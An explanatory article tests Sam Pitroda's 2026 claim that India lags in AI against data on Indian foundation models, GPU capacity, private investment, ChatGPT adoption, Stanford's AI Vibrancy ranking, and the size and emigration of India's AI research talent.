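# Sam Pitroda's claim that India is lagging in AI

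## What Pitroda said and who he is

Sam Pitroda is an Indian telecom engineer, a former adviser to two prime ministers and a senior figure in the Indian National Congress, the country's main opposition party. On 28 August 2026 the news agency IANS published an interview with him by its correspondent Lalit K Jha, filed from New York. "India is in a bad position in AI," Pitroda said, adding that Indians themselves are in a good one. He said the country has no AI policy and asked for a government project to settle court cases using AI. Indian politicians had been arguing since the start of the year about what the country has to show for its AI talent.

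### The interview

Pitroda's own phrases were "bad position" and "very little progress". The word "lagging" comes from the Free Press Journal, which put it in the headline above the agency's text. According to a note at the foot of the article, the paper's editors changed nothing else. Chouhan (2026), in *Indias AI Progress Lags Despite Global Contributions*, rewrote the story for Udaipur Kiran, a local news site in Rajasthan, and softened the complaint to "slow progress". Jha's *'India in bad position on AI'* (2026), which is the story's original title, kept closer to Pitroda's wording.

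In the published interview, Pitroda did not rank India against other countries or give figures for its models, chips or spending, although the word "lagging" in the headline suggests a race with the United States and China. "Bad position" could mean that India ranks low globally, or that it has done little with AI for its own people, given the talent it has. Most of what he went on to say fits the second reading better.

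He spoke loosely, as people do in interviews, but his argument breaks down into five claims:

1. Indians do well in AI and India does not. Pitroda called these "two separate things": many of the people who shape the technology are Indian, and the nation has made very little progress with it.
2. India has no AI policy and no direction, and it does not use AI in governance, which presumably means the state's own work.
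3. A country should judge its progress in AI by whether the technology solves ordinary people's problems. AI for banks, stock markets or the Western world is "okay", he said, but "it doesn't interest me".
4. Tools made for India will serve the world. Other developing countries have similar troubles, and he gave the slow courts of Latin America as a case.
5. India has built its own technology before. He pointed to the Centre for Development of Telematics (C-DOT), the state telecom laboratory that he helped to found in the 1980s, and said that such work trained the people who later powered the country's IT industry.

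From these he concluded that India should start a "special technology mission on AI to settle court cases". A technology mission is a time-limited government programme that applies technology to one named public problem. "Get that done, then I'd be very happy," he said. He then mostly asked questions: how AI will improve education, whether it can bring down the cost of healthcare, and how it will help farmers. He offered no method, budget or date for any of this, so the interview is better read as a list of priorities than as a plan.

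The five claims call for different kinds of evidence. Public records can show whether India has an AI policy and whether its courts and ministries use AI. How to judge a country's progress is a question of values, which statistics can't settle. Part of Pitroda's standard, the sentence about "ordinary people", is a paraphrase by the reporter, Jha. The standard reflects a complaint Pitroda says he has made for 40 years, that the "best brains in the world are busy solving problems of the rich". His claim that Indian products will succeed abroad is a forecast, which one can test only against products India has already exported.

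If AI should be judged by whether it solves ordinary people's problems, as Pitroda says, then India's place in the world table of models tells us rather little about whether it is in a bad position. A country could train one of the best models in the world without helping a farmer or a litigant, or it could use a rented foreign model to clear its court backlog. By this standard, his charge that the state does not use AI matters most. The standard also fits a little awkwardly with his support for "indigenous development", since somebody who has waited ten years for a judgment has no obvious reason to care where the software came from. Pitroda's answer, as far as he gave one, is that building technology at home trains people, and that their skills outlast the product. He credited IT with seven million jobs in India and with lifting at least seven million families out of poverty. IANS printed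 his figures without a source.

### Units and terms

Indian sources count in lakh (100,000) and crore (10 million). Shaastra's *Scaling the summit* (2026) puts attendance at the AI summit in New Delhi that February at over five lakh footfalls, or more than half a million visits. The IndiaAI Mission, the central government's AI programme, has an outlay of Rs 10,371.92 crore (about 104 billion rupees) over five years, according to Sahdev's *Why India's AI mission is funding the wrong half* (2026). The Cabinet approved the programme in March 2024, more than two years before Pitroda said that India had no policy, so there is an obvious objection to his second claim if one takes it literally.

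A GPU, or graphics processing unit, is the kind of chip developers use to train and run AI models. It does many simple calculations at once, which is most of what training and running a model requires. Sahdev compares building an AI system to cooking. The GPUs are the stove, and the ingredients are the text, speech, images and records the system learns from.

A foundation model is a large AI model, trained on broad data, that others can adapt to many tasks. The same model might translate a court order, summarise a patient's notes and answer a question about crop disease. A frontier model is one of the most capable foundation models in the world at a given time. Prabhu and Mathur (2026), in *India's AI opportunity lies beyond the race for bigger models*, use the term for GPT-6 Astra, which the American company OpenAI reportedly trained on more than 100,000 GPUs. A country can have its own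 foundation models without having a frontier model, and people who disagree about whether India is "behind" are often talking about different kinds of model.

### His career

Pitroda, who is 84, comes from a Gujarati family in Odisha, in eastern India. He studied at Maharaja Sayajirao University and then at the Illinois Institute of Technology in Chicago. In the 1980s he advised Prime Minister Rajiv Gandhi, and IANS associates him mainly with C-DOT and the spread of public telecommunications in those years. Under a later Congress prime minister, Manmohan Singh, he headed the National Knowledge Commission, which the government set up in 2005 to advise on education, research and the knowledge economy. He now chairs the Indian Overseas Congress, the party's organisation for Indians abroad.

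He therefore knows first-hand how an Indian government builds technology, as few critics of its AI programme do. But when he cites the 1980s as proof of what the state can do, he is describing his own work, so his account needs support from other sources.

### The political setting

Both prime ministers Pitroda advised led Congress governments. The Bharatiya Janata Party (BJP) has governed India under Narendra Modi since 2014, with Congress in opposition. Pitroda's claim in 2026 that India has no direction in AI therefore implies that Modi's government has not provided one, though he did not mention Modi in the published interview.

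The two parties were already arguing over AI by then. In February 2026 the government hosted the India AI Impact Summit in New Delhi. Rahul Gandhi, the Congress leader of the opposition in parliament, called it a "disorganised PR spectacle" that showed off Chinese products instead of drawing on India's talent and data, as The Statesman (2026) reported. Organisers had told one exhibitor, Galgotias University, to leave after a dispute over where its robotic dog came from. A BJP spokesman, Gaurav Bhatia, replied that people without "intelligence" should not comment on artificial intelligence, according to Outlook India's *BJP Hits Back at Rahul Gandhi Over AI Summit Remarks*. Congress workers then protested at the venue. The minister for electronics and IT responded that exhibitors had found the protest shameful and that Congress did not want innovation, according to News On AIR's *Union Minister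 Ashwini Vaishnaw says Congress act at AI Summit ‘shameful’* (2026).

A second row followed in June, when Dario Amodei, who runs the American AI company Anthropic, recalled the summit as "extremely disorganised". The parties took the same positions as before. Outlook India's *Can India Win the AI Race?*, published during the row, argued that infrastructure, research and computing power would decide the outcome, rather than events.

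Neither side in these exchanges had much reason to be fair. Opposition politicians benefit from stressing what the government has failed to do, and ministers from treating criticism of the programme as hostility to progress. Pitroda's remarks and the government's account of its own success therefore both deserve scepticism. Partisan claims can still be true, though, and most of what Pitroda said about policy and governance can be checked against public records.

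Pitroda's words do not commit his party either. In May 2024, during a general election, he resigned as chairman of the Indian Overseas Congress after making comments on the appearance of Indians that the BJP called "racist". Before news of the resignation came out, the senior Congress leader Jairam Ramesh had called his analogies "most unfortunate and unacceptable" and said that the party dissociated itself from them, according to Business Today (2024). The party gave him the post back on 26 June, as The Tribune's *Sam Pitroda reappointed Indian Overseas Congress chairman* reports. There has been no such breach over AI. Rahul Gandhi's line about unused talent is close to Pitroda's first claim, though the mission for the courts appears to be Pitroda's own idea.

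### How people received the remarks

The August interview drew little attention. Most outlets that carried it reprinted the agency's text or lightly rewrote it, and there is no known public reply from the government or the BJP. Little can be inferred from the silence, because ministers may have thought the remarks too minor to answer or may not have seen them.

Three weeks later, Vinay Kwatra, India's ambassador to the United States, responded to similar doubts without mentioning Pitroda. He was speaking in Seattle on 17 September to a gathering of more than 40 technology executives of Indian origin, some of whom had questioned India's AI capabilities, talent and infrastructure. Kwatra replied that "all questions on AI get answered on outcome at the level of society", IANS (2026) reported. He gave the example of a small grocer, who would pay Rs 300 a month for AI only if it did something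 useful for the shop.

That is very nearly Pitroda's third claim, though Kwatra represented the government Pitroda was criticising. But Pitroda wants the state to pick a problem and set up a mission to solve it, while Kwatra expected AI to spread at whatever pace society could absorb and infrastructure could support, with money following useful results. Kwatra also said that people who ask why India lacks large language models (the kind of AI behind chatbots) should ask Indian companies as well as the government. The two men's stated aims therefore don't quite fit the usual picture of a critic who wants social benefit and a government that wants prestige.

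### The praise for Modi in November

Pitroda criticised the government more sharply in the autumn. In *Wish more people would speak like that as they galvanised society* (2026), an interview IANS published on 15 October, he spoke of an "ultimate attack on Democracy", accused those in power of capturing institutions and controlling the media, and praised the courage of the Cockroach Janta Party, a youth protest movement.

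Four weeks later, Pitroda surprised both parties by praising Modi. In IANS's *PM Modi very kind, warm, hardworking* (2026), published on 12 November, the agency asked him about Modi and reminded him that Sonia Gandhi, a former Congress president, had once called the prime minister a "big orator". Pitroda agreed, and called Modi a "Gujarati friend" whom he respected as a person and had visited at home several times. He still objected to Modi's ideology and worldview, but said that he could disagree with him and still have dinner with him.

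Modi answered the same day on X with Diwali and Gujarati New Year greetings to "Sam Bhai" (brother Sam) and his wife, as IANS's *'Gujarati friend'* (2026) reports. Pitroda thanked "Narendra Bhai" in return, according to Prokerala's *Sam Pitroda thanks PM Modi for Diwali greetings, reciprocates warm wishes* (2026), which still describes him as a close aide to Rahul Gandhi and a vocal critic of the government.

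Pitroda's own side was more critical of his praise for Modi than the BJP was. IANS's *Opposition questions Sam Pitroda’s praise for PM Modi; BJP welcomes remarks* (2026) quotes the Congress leader Hussain Dalwai, who wondered whether Pitroda was about to switch sides and asked how a man who lives abroad could know what was happening in India. Shakti Singh Yadav of the Rashtriya Janata Dal, another opposition party, said that Pitroda shifts his position to suit himself and that his statements carry no weight. T.R. Srinivas of the BJP saw a "change of heart" but thought it too early to guess the reason. His party colleague V. Muraleedharan, a former minister, said the praise was welcome if Pitroda had come to recognise the truth.

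Dalwai's jibe about living abroad would apply equally to an interview from New York about Indian courts and farms, but it is a weak argument in either case because where a man lives does not determine whether his facts are right. Pitroda, Modi and the party figures did not mention AI in their reported remarks that November, and Pitroda did not retract anything he had said about it in August.

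## How far India is behind in models, computing power, money and use

Pitroda claimed that India is in a "bad position" in AI. The country trails far behind the leaders in frontier models, computing power and investment. It has more weekly ChatGPT users than any other country, though far fewer per person than the United States. It also ranks third on a well-known index that combines many such measures, and the government can cite that rank against Pitroda.

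### Models

Countries are usually compared by their number of notable AI models, which the research group Epoch AI selects. American institutions released 50 in 2025, Chinese institutions 30 and South Korean institutions five, according to the *AI Index Report 2026*, a yearly survey by Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI. Britain, Canada, France and Hong Kong had one each. India does not appear in the report's chart.

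Epoch AI's researchers choose the models by hand, using criteria such as an advance on the state of the art, historical significance or a high number of citations. A model counts for a country if at least one author of the paper introducing it works at an institution there, so the same model can count for two countries. A model that Indian engineers build at Google in California counts as American, which is one way Indians can do well in AI while India does not, as Pitroda complained.

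The chart's blank for India doesn't prove that India produced no notable models. The chart covers only selected places, and its figures add up to 89, while Stanford HAI elsewhere counts 95 notable models for the year. An Indian model or two could be among the other six, though none of the 20 organisations listed as producers in 2025 is Indian. India is not alone in having few or none, since no place in the chart outside the US, China and South Korea produced more than one. Three firms (OpenAI, Google and Alibaba) account for 42 of the models.

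The count also predates India's best-known attempts at building foundation models. Stanford HAI took its data from Epoch AI on 12 February 2026, four days before the AI summit in New Delhi opened. At the summit Sarvam, a start-up in Bengaluru, presented two foundation models with 30 billion and 105 billion parameters, the numbers a model adjusts as it learns. Among other Indian developers, BharatGen, a publicly funded consortium led by the Indian Institute of Technology Bombay, builds models for Indian languages, and the company Gnani works mainly on speech. A count for 2026 could include some of this work if Epoch AI judges it notable.

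Sarvam's larger model has 105 billion parameters, about a tenth of the highest counts that developers report. Those counts have stayed near one trillion for three years, though several leading American labs have stopped publishing theirs. However, size is a poor guide to quality. Stanford HAI cites OLMo 3.1 Think 32B, which has nearly 90 times fewer parameters than Grok 4, a large American model from 2025, and gets comparable results on several benchmarks. OLMo's developers achieved this by pruning and carefully selecting the training data. An Indian developer could in principle do the same, but a model that matched a leading one from 2025 would still be behind those of late 2026.

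Analysts interviewed for *Global calls to slow AI advancement are growing* (2026), an article by the Singapore broadcaster CNA, said in October that India was not yet advancing the AI frontier. They considered wider adoption and managing its consequences more immediate concerns for the country. Pitroda would probably agree with these priorities. Epoch AI's criteria might not capture a speech model that was useful to farmers but far from the frontier.

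### Computing power

The IndiaAI Mission has roughly 38,000 GPUs for researchers, start-ups and public bodies to use. Stanford HAI puts the world's AI computing capacity at 17.1 million H100-equivalents, a unit equal to one H100, a widely used GPU from the American company Nvidia. If each of the Mission's chips counts as one H100, its share of the world total is:

38,000 ÷ 17,100,000 = 0.0022, or about 0.2%

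India has about 18% of the world's people. Some of the Mission's chips are more powerful than an H100 and others less, so their share is approximate, but it would stay below 0.5% even if the average chip were twice as powerful as an H100. The whole public pool is less than 40% of what OpenAI reportedly used to train GPT-6 Astra alone.

World computing capacity has also grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. At that pace, the Mission would need around 125,000 H100-equivalents a year later to keep its 0.2% share. If a government buys a fixed number of chips over five years, its share will shrink every year, however well it runs the programme.

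Private data centres add to the Mission's chips and may soon matter more. OpenAI and the Tata group plan to build AI infrastructure in India with a first phase of 100 megawatts (MW), which could later grow to 1 gigawatt (GW), according to *印度ChatGPT周活跃用户超美国，登顶全球最大市场* (2026), a report on the Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网). The world has 17.1 million H100-equivalents and about 29.6 GW of AI data-centre power, or some 58,000 H100-equivalents for every 100 MW. By that ratio, the project's first phase would hold about one and a half times as many chips as the Mission's pool. At 1 GW, it would equal more than 3% of today's world capacity.

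Whether to count such a site as India's own computing power depends on why one wants India to have it. A hospital that rents capacity may only care about the price and whether patients' records stay in the country. Someone who, like Pitroda, favours "indigenous development" will care that an American company's models run there. No country can be fully independent at present, because one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost every leading AI chip, including those in American data centres.

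### Money

According to *Inside the AI Index* (Lynch, 2026), Stanford HAI's summary of its own report, private investors put $285.9 billion into AI in the United States in 2025 and $12.4 billion in China. India attracted about $4.1 billion. The US total was about 70 times India's and the Chinese total three times India's, so India is much closer to China than China is to the US.

The differences are starker per person, with investment of roughly $3 in India, $9 in China and more than $800 in the United States. India received a little over 1% of the world total of $344.7 billion.

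China's figure almost certainly understates what the country spends. Lynch points out that the Chinese state also invests through government guidance funds, which put an estimated $912 billion into many industries, including AI, between 2000 and 2023. Public money adds much less to India's total. Daily Excelsior's *India ranks 3rd in Stanford University Global AI Vibrancy tool* (2025), a story from the news agency PTI, gives India's public pledge as $1.25 billion, about the same as the IndiaAI Mission's five-year budget. Spread evenly, that is $250 million a year, or about 6% of what private investors put in during 2025. Canada, with about 40 million people, pledged $2.4 billion.

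"Private investment" here means money that AI start-ups receive, so it leaves out the largest sums that foreign companies have promised India. Google said in October 2025 that it would invest about $15 billion over five years in an AI hub at Visakhapatnam. That December, Microsoft pledged $17.5 billion over four years, and the next day Amazon pledged more than $35 billion by 2030. Amazon's figure covers all its Indian businesses, including shopping and deliveries, so not all of it is for AI.

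Even with that discount, the three pledges are far larger than anything Indian AI start-ups have raised. But the money is promised over several years, and much of it goes to data centres. If the companies keep their word, the pledges should narrow India's gap in computing power. They do less to help a start-up pay for a training run, unless cheap local capacity follows.

### Use

In early November 2026, Prabhjeet Singh, who runs OpenAI's business in India, told The Economic Times that India now has more weekly ChatGPT users than any other country. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Executive Says India Is ChatGPT’s Largest Market by Weekly Users* (2026), he also said the number had doubled since January but gave no starting figure or current total. The last public number is from February, when OpenAI said it had more than 100 million weekly users in India, still fewer than in the US. All of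 these figures come from OpenAI, which has an interest in reporting high numbers.

A hundred million people is about 7% of India's population. If the January figure was close to the February one, doubling it gives a rough estimate of 200 million, or 14%. India has a little over four times as many people as the US, so when the two countries had equal numbers of users, an American was about four times as likely as an Indian to use ChatGPT in a given week.

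Lynch reports that 28.3% of Americans use generative AI, the kind that produces text or images. That ranks the US only 24th in the world, so it is not an especially demanding benchmark. The rate is 61% in Singapore and 54% in the United Arab Emirates. Adoption rises strongly with income per person, so a low rate is expected in a country as poor as India. Its large number of users mostly reflects its population.

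Students are a big part of that total. Dhruvaraj (2026) reports in *India is OpenAI’s biggest student market globally* that India has more students using ChatGPT than any other country, and that OpenAI is supplying more than 100,000 licences for its education version. The institutions receiving them include the Indian Institute of Management in Ahmedabad and the All India Institute of Medical Sciences in New Delhi, both among the country's most selective. The licences cover a tiny share of India's tens of millions of college students, most of whom presumably use the ordinary free or cheap versions.

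There is less evidence about AI use by workers. According to 凤凰网, Prabhjeet Singh said that Indian business customers were moving from early trials to routine use, but he gave no figures.

Price helps to explain the growth. OpenAI introduced its ChatGPT Go plan in India in August 2025 at under $5 a month, then made it free for a year to Indians who signed up from 4 November 2025, according to *OpenAI：印度反超美国，成 ChatGPT 最大消费者市场* (杨, 2026), an article for the Chinese technology site DoNews. The first free years ended the day the article appeared. OpenAI will now find out how many Indians will pay, which is close to Ambassador Kwatra's test of the small grocer. Those who won't pay can return to the basic free version, so the number of users need not fall much.

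Language is the next obstacle. Prabhjeet Singh said most of India does not use English as its main language, so OpenAI is concentrating on Hindi and regional languages, voice, and products for cheap Android phones. The people it has yet to reach probably include many of the "ordinary people" in Pitroda's standard. Heavy use by English-speaking students is some progress, but it is little evidence of whether AI has reached litigants or small farmers.

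### Why India ranks third on Stanford's index

Stanford HAI also publishes the Global AI Vibrancy Tool, which combines many measures into one score for each of 36 countries. In the latest edition, the US scores 78.6, China 36.95 and India 21.59. South Korea follows with 17.24 and Britain with 16.64, as Daily Excelsior reports. India is the only lower-middle-income country ranked so high, according to NDTV's *India Ranks 3rd In AI Competitiveness After US And China* (2025). A minister who says India is third in the world in AI can therefore cite a respectable source, even though India's score is little more than a quarter of the American one.

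How can a country with no notable model in the chart and 0.2% of the world's computing power in its public programme come third? Fattorini, Maslej and colleagues (2024), in *The Global AI Vibrancy Tool*, explain the method for the previous edition, which used 42 indicators. They first put each indicator on a scale from 0 to 100:

score = 100 × (country's value − lowest value) ÷ (highest value − lowest value)

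The US, for example, made 61 notable models in 2023 and China made 15. If the lowest country made none, the US scores 100 on that indicator and China about 25. The researchers then average the indicators within each of eight "pillars", such as research, the economy and infrastructure, giving some indicators more weight than others. The final score is a weighted average of the pillars.

The weights decide a great deal. Four senior members of the AI Index team each proposed a set, and the team took the median. Multiplying the weight of an indicator within its pillar by the weight of the pillar gives its share of the final score:

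| What the 2024 edition measures | Share of the final score |
|---|---|
| Infrastructure, including supercomputers and internet speed | 17.1% |
| Research papers and their citations | 11.8% |
| AI projects on GitHub and the stars users give them | 6.1% |
| Social-media discussion of AI | 5.7% |
| Whether the country has a national AI strategy | 4.4% |
| Notable models | 3.7% |
| Private investment in AI start-ups | 3.6% |

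A country that made no notable models would thus lose fewer than four points out of 100. GitHub, a website where programmers share code, counts for more than that, and so do social-media posts about AI. In the 2023 data, India came second for both the number of AI projects on GitHub and the volume of social-media posts about AI. It ranked first for citations of conference papers and third for papers in journals. A government can also earn up to 4.4 points for having a national AI strategy, whatever the strategy achieves.

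Most of the indicators that help India are totals, which favour a country of more than 1.4 billion people. Fattorini and colleagues also published a ranking per person for 2023, in which Luxembourg came first with 46.84 points, Singapore second with 43.72 and the US third with 27.29. They also name Finland, Ireland, Israel, Britain, Switzerland and Sweden as scoring especially well per person, but not India, which came fourth on totals that year. Totals matter more for a country's weight in the world, but Pitroda's complaint is mainly about what a typical citizen is likely to encounter, and rates per person are more relevant to that.

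*The Global AI Vibrancy Tool 2025* (Fattorini, Maslej and colleagues, 2025), the latest edition, dates from November 2025 and covers data up to 2024. Its data were nearly two years behind events when Pitroda spoke. The researchers also shortened the list of indicators, from 42 to 23 in seven pillars according to AI Spectrum India, an industry website. The weights in the table therefore show how the index works but do not exactly reproduce India's score of 21.59.

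Most of India's apparent jump from seventh place to third in a year, which Indian newspapers widely repeated, may come from this revision of the method. The seventh place is the new edition's figure for 2023, but the previous edition had ranked India fourth for that year, with 25.54 points. Comparing the two editions as published shows a rise of only one place. Fattorini and colleagues had warned that countries below the top few sit close together, so small changes in the weights can reorder them.

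India's strength in the new edition is mostly in its people. The Free Press Journal (2026) reports that the country ranks first for the spread of AI skills and for AI hiring. Both indicators rely on data from LinkedIn, whose members are hardly typical of the Indian workforce. In the opinion piece *Talent Trumps Tech*, Singh (2025), a senior police officer, celebrates the rank but calls infrastructure India's "Achilles' heel", which fits the figures on computing power. Singh also sees a "tangible uptick" in policy and governance, but PTI reports that India fell five places on that pillar.

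Stanford HAI's *Global AI Vibrancy Tool* page invites users to change the weights to suit their own view of what matters. Doing so would not help Pitroda much, because the 2024 indicators include almost nothing on whether people or institutions use AI. Fattorini and colleagues considered including the share of businesses that use it, but dropped the idea because the surveys covered too few countries. The indicators also leave out court backlogs, hospital bills and harvests. India's third place is fair evidence of an active AI sector with many skilled people and a great deal of research, but it is not evidence against his charge that the technology has done little for ordinary Indians.

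## Indian AI talent at home and abroad

When Pitroda said that Indians are in a good position in AI, he seems to have meant the people who shape the technology, many of them in the United States. He was right about them. India itself has about 50,000 leading AI researchers and developers, more than any country except the US in a dataset that excludes China. But India is short of people with doctorates, and it has long lost many of its best graduates to foreign universities. The net outflow in 2025, which Indian newspapers reported with some alarm, was probably only about 200 people.

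### Which Indians

People of Indian origin hold some of the most powerful jobs in AI. Sundar Pichai runs Google and Satya Nadella runs Microsoft. Ashish Vaswani and Niki Parmar, who took their first degrees in India, were among the eight people who wrote the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind almost all of today's chatbots. Both had gone to the University of Southern California for graduate study and were working at Google by the time it was published.

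There seems to be no reliable count of Indian-born AI researchers in foreign laboratories. The figures below record where researchers live, so an Indian-born researcher in California counts toward the American total. Pitroda's claim about Indians abroad therefore rests on well-known examples, though there are many.

Pitroda's word "Indians" could cover emigrants, researchers who live in India, and the far more numerous workers who have AI skills but do no research, such as a programmer who adds a chatbot to a bank's website. Success among emigrants needn't carry over to the other groups. For example, a country can have world-famous emigrants and still struggle to find a professor of machine learning for a state university.

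### Researchers who live in India

The best figures come from Zeki, a British company that tracks AI talent. It looks for people who have contributed to AI research, data collections or new models, and leaves out those who only apply existing technology. Zeki has identified 658,000 of them outside China, according to the appendix in which Stanford HAI explains the method. Stanford HAI gives totals for 21 countries in 2025, along with the share of people at each level of education. Multiplying the two gives a rough number of PhDs:

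| Country | Leading AI authors and inventors | Share with a PhD | Approximate number of PhDs |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 220,520 | 42.0% | 92,600 |
| India | 50,460 | 18.5% | 9,300 |
| Germany | 48,520 | 25.8% | 12,500 |
| United Kingdom | 34,370 | 51.1% | 17,600 |
| Canada | 31,450 | 36.6% | 11,500 |

India falls from second place to fifth if one counts only PhDs. Among the 21 countries, only Brazil has a lower share of PhDs. About a third of India's researchers and developers have a bachelor's degree as their highest qualification, a higher share than in any other country on the chart. The PhD numbers may include some current students, because Zeki lists people under the degree they are working towards.

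A doctorate is the usual training for inventing new methods, and universities need people with PhDs to train the next group. India's shortage of PhDs probably matters more for building frontier models than for adapting existing ones to Indian languages or farming. It doesn't mean that India's 50,000 people are weak, since plenty of excellent engineers have no doctorate.

The total is also small relative to India's population, at about 3.5 leading AI authors and inventors per 100,000 inhabitants, against 65 in the US and 110 in Switzerland. Zeki counts people by where they live, so an engineer in Google's Bengaluru office adds to India's total even if the product is American.

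### Workers with AI skills

India leads the world on a LinkedIn measure of AI skills. Stanford HAI reports that AI skills among LinkedIn members in India are 2.95 times as prominent as the world average, compared with 2.02 times in the US and 1.83 times in Germany. The Indian government's Press Information Bureau has cited an earlier value of 2.5 as evidence of the country's readiness for AI.

LinkedIn finds the 50 skills most characteristic of each occupation in a country and works out what share of them are AI skills. If four of the 50 skills typical of engineers relate to AI, the figure for engineers is 8%. LinkedIn compares the country's share with the world average for the same occupations. A score of 2.95 means that India's share is 2.95 times that average, not that Indians are three times as good at AI or that three times as many of them work in it.

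LinkedIn members choose which skills to list, and the site doesn't test them. An Indian programmer in a crowded job market has a good reason to add "machine learning" after a short course. The score is also much higher for Indian men (3.05) than for Indian women (1.94).

India comes out much lower on a stricter LinkedIn measure, which counts members who list at least two AI engineering skills or have held an AI job. Stanford HAI reports that they make up 1.01% of members in India, level with Canada and about half the share in Israel. But India's share has more than doubled since 2019, and only the United Arab Emirates has seen faster growth.

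Employers' demand for AI workers is harder to judge. In 2024, AI hiring in India grew 33.4% faster than hiring overall, the biggest lead in the world, according to *India tops in AI hiring but trails in talent retention*, an article in the Indian trade press. The lead shrank to 4.4% in 2025. In April 2026, LinkedIn put annual growth in the hiring of AI engineers in India at 59.5%, again the world's highest, according to LatestLY's *Hiring Surge in India*. This figure appears to be plain growth rather than growth relative to other jobs, so it isn't directly comparable with the others.

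The Dialogue, a think tank, surveyed 308 people and organisations involved in Indian AI and found that the main constraints were a shortage of skilled talent and poorly standardised data, according to Rediff's *Report Highlights Key Challenges For India's AI Growth* (2026). A country can top LinkedIn's skills ranking and still have a talent shortage if many people know how to use AI tools but few can build AI systems.

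### How many people leave

India had a net flow of −16.9 in 2025, the largest outflow of the 21 countries in Stanford HAI's chart, followed by Canada at −7.1. Net flow is the number of people moving in minus the number moving out. The chart labels the values only as a 12-month rolling average, so it is unclear what period the −16.9 covers.

The numbers themselves give a strong clue. Every value on the chart is a whole number of twelfths: India's −16.92 is −203 ÷ 12, and Canada's −7.08 is −85 ÷ 12. One would expect this pattern if Zeki counted people each month and averaged 12 months. On that reading:

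16.92 × 12 = 203 people a year

203 ÷ 50,460 = 0.004, or 0.4% of India's leading AI authors and inventors

The headline of ETV Bharat's *India Holds World’s 2nd Largest AI Talent Pool* (2026) nevertheless continues "But Much Of It Is Leaving". ThePrint's *India leads in AI talent, but also brain drain & anxiety* (2026) opens with the claim that India sends more AI researchers abroad than any other country. A net flow can't support that claim because it doesn't show how many people moved each way. With a net loss of 203 researchers, India could have lost 250 and gained 47, or lost 2,203 and gained 2,000. The data also leaves out China.

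The figure of 203 may also be too low. Researchers often update their online profiles months after a move, and Zeki leaves them at their last known address until they do, so some departures in 2025 will probably show up only in later data. Zeki also works from people's careers in companies and universities, so it may miss students who take the common route of going abroad straight after a first degree, before holding any job in India.

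As a rough check, LinkedIn's data puts India's net loss of AI talent in 2025 at 1.28 people per 10,000 members, down from 1.55 in the previous edition of the AI Index. About 101 of every 10,000 members count as AI talent, so the net loss was roughly 1.3% of India's AI talent, three times the rate in Zeki's data. Stanford HAI's two charts of this measure give different figures for several countries (Luxembourg gains 5.23 on one and 7.76 on the other), so even the first decimal place is doubtful.

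Both estimates are small compared with the growth in people with AI skills. AI talent as a share of India's LinkedIn members grew by about 14% a year between 2019 and 2025. This comparison makes India's position look somewhat better than it is, because a new graduate who lists two AI skills on a profile does not replace an experienced researcher who moves abroad.

A small outflow in 2025 is also a poor guide to earlier years. The scale of India's chart runs down to −350, compared with −40 for most countries, which suggests that India was losing around 300 people a month at the peak. The US net inflow peaked at 324.6 a month in 2022 and fell to 26.0 in 2025. Most of the people who left India in the years of large outflows presumably still live abroad, but the 2025 figure doesn't count them.

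### Where Indian-trained researchers work

*The Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0*, from the American think tank MacroPolo, traced where researchers with papers at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, went after their undergraduate degrees, and treated the country of that degree as their origin. In 2019 nearly all the top researchers with Indian undergraduate degrees went abroad, but by 2022 about a fifth stayed in India.

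This is the clearest evidence for Pitroda's distinction, since four out of five of these researchers worked for institutions outside India. However, the data is four years old and covers a small elite. Over the same period, China's share of the world's top AI researchers by origin rose from 29% to 47%, and more of them worked at home. India also kept more of its top researchers, but its share of the world's total fell.

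### Why researchers leave

Many emigrants first leave India for a doctorate. A graduate of the Indian Institutes of Technology who wants to do AI research needs a supervisor, and India has few senior AI researchers relative to its number of engineering graduates. American universities have more of them and pay doctoral students better. In 2023 the Indian government set its standard fellowship for new doctoral students at Rs 37,000 a month, or roughly $5,000 a year, though a prime minister's fellowship pays a select few about twice that. Leading American computer-science departments often pay $35,000 or more. Living costs in India are much lower, but the gap is still large enough to matter to a student with offers from both countries.

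Researchers in India also have less funding and computing power than those in the US. India spends well under 1% of its national income on research and development, while the US spends about 3.5%. A professor with a small grant can't rent hundreds of GPUs for a month, so a doctoral student in India may have to choose questions that need little computing. The IndiaAI Mission's shared chips should ease this problem if academics can get enough time on them. Frontier laboratories have far more chips, and a student abroad can get access to them through a summer internship.

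By the end of a doctorate, a researcher in the US has contacts and perhaps a job offer at a salary that hardly any Indian employer can match. Going home then means giving up money, colleagues and often the chance to work on the largest models. Researchers may stay for these reasons without disliking India, so a patriotic appeal or a slightly higher salary in Bengaluru would persuade few of them to return.

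Visa rules limit how many people can act on these incentives. Indians receive about seven in ten H-1Bs, the main American visa for skilled workers. In September 2025 President Donald Trump ordered that, for an initial 12 months, employers pay $100,000 for each new application for a worker outside the US. Immigration officials then exempted foreign students already in the US who switch to an H-1B. The fee therefore made it much harder to hire an engineer directly from Bengaluru but left the route through an American university largely open.

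The fee can't explain most of the 2025 decline, since it applied for only the last three months of the year. In April 2025, Zeki had predicted that the US would attract less talent. According to Quinn's *Is America Losing Its Edge In the Global Race for AI Talent?*, the company cited cuts to federal science funding, less hiring by large technology firms and other countries' efforts to build their own AI. ThePrint similarly argues that researchers are starting to stay in India because the US has become less accessible, and that India's own weaknesses remain. If so, the outflow could grow again under a more welcoming American government.

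### How emigrants help India

Emigrants send money home, invest in Indian companies and pass on what they learn. Google and Microsoft, which both have Indian-born chief executives, have made two of the largest pledges to build data centres in India, although the size of the Indian market would have attracted them anyway.

The chance to emigrate can also encourage people to train. According to the economists Gaurav Khanna and Nicolas Morales, Indian students took up computer science during the American technology boom of the 1990s and 2000s partly in the hope of a US job. Because the US limited the number of visas, many of them stayed in India, and their skills helped its IT industry grow. The same may be happening in AI, in which case foreign demand would partly explain why Indian LinkedIn users list so many AI skills.

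Research on inventors is less encouraging. Ajay Agrawal, Devesh Kapur and colleagues (2011), in *Brain drain or brain bank?*, used citations in Indian patents to compare what inventors learn from people nearby with what they learn from Indians abroad. They found that emigration reduced access to knowledge at home on average, because inventors lost more when a nearby colleague left than they gained from having a contact overseas. For India's most important inventions, though, contacts abroad were especially valuable. The same may be true of frontier AI, since a few American companies hold much of the know-how, but those companies forbid their staff to share most of it.

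### Who comes back

Some of those who leave India return. Both founders of Sarvam, the Bengaluru start-up, earned their doctorates abroad, Vivek Raghavan at Carnegie Mellon University in the US and Pratyush Kumar at ETH Zurich in Switzerland. Pitroda also came back from Chicago to work on India's telephones.

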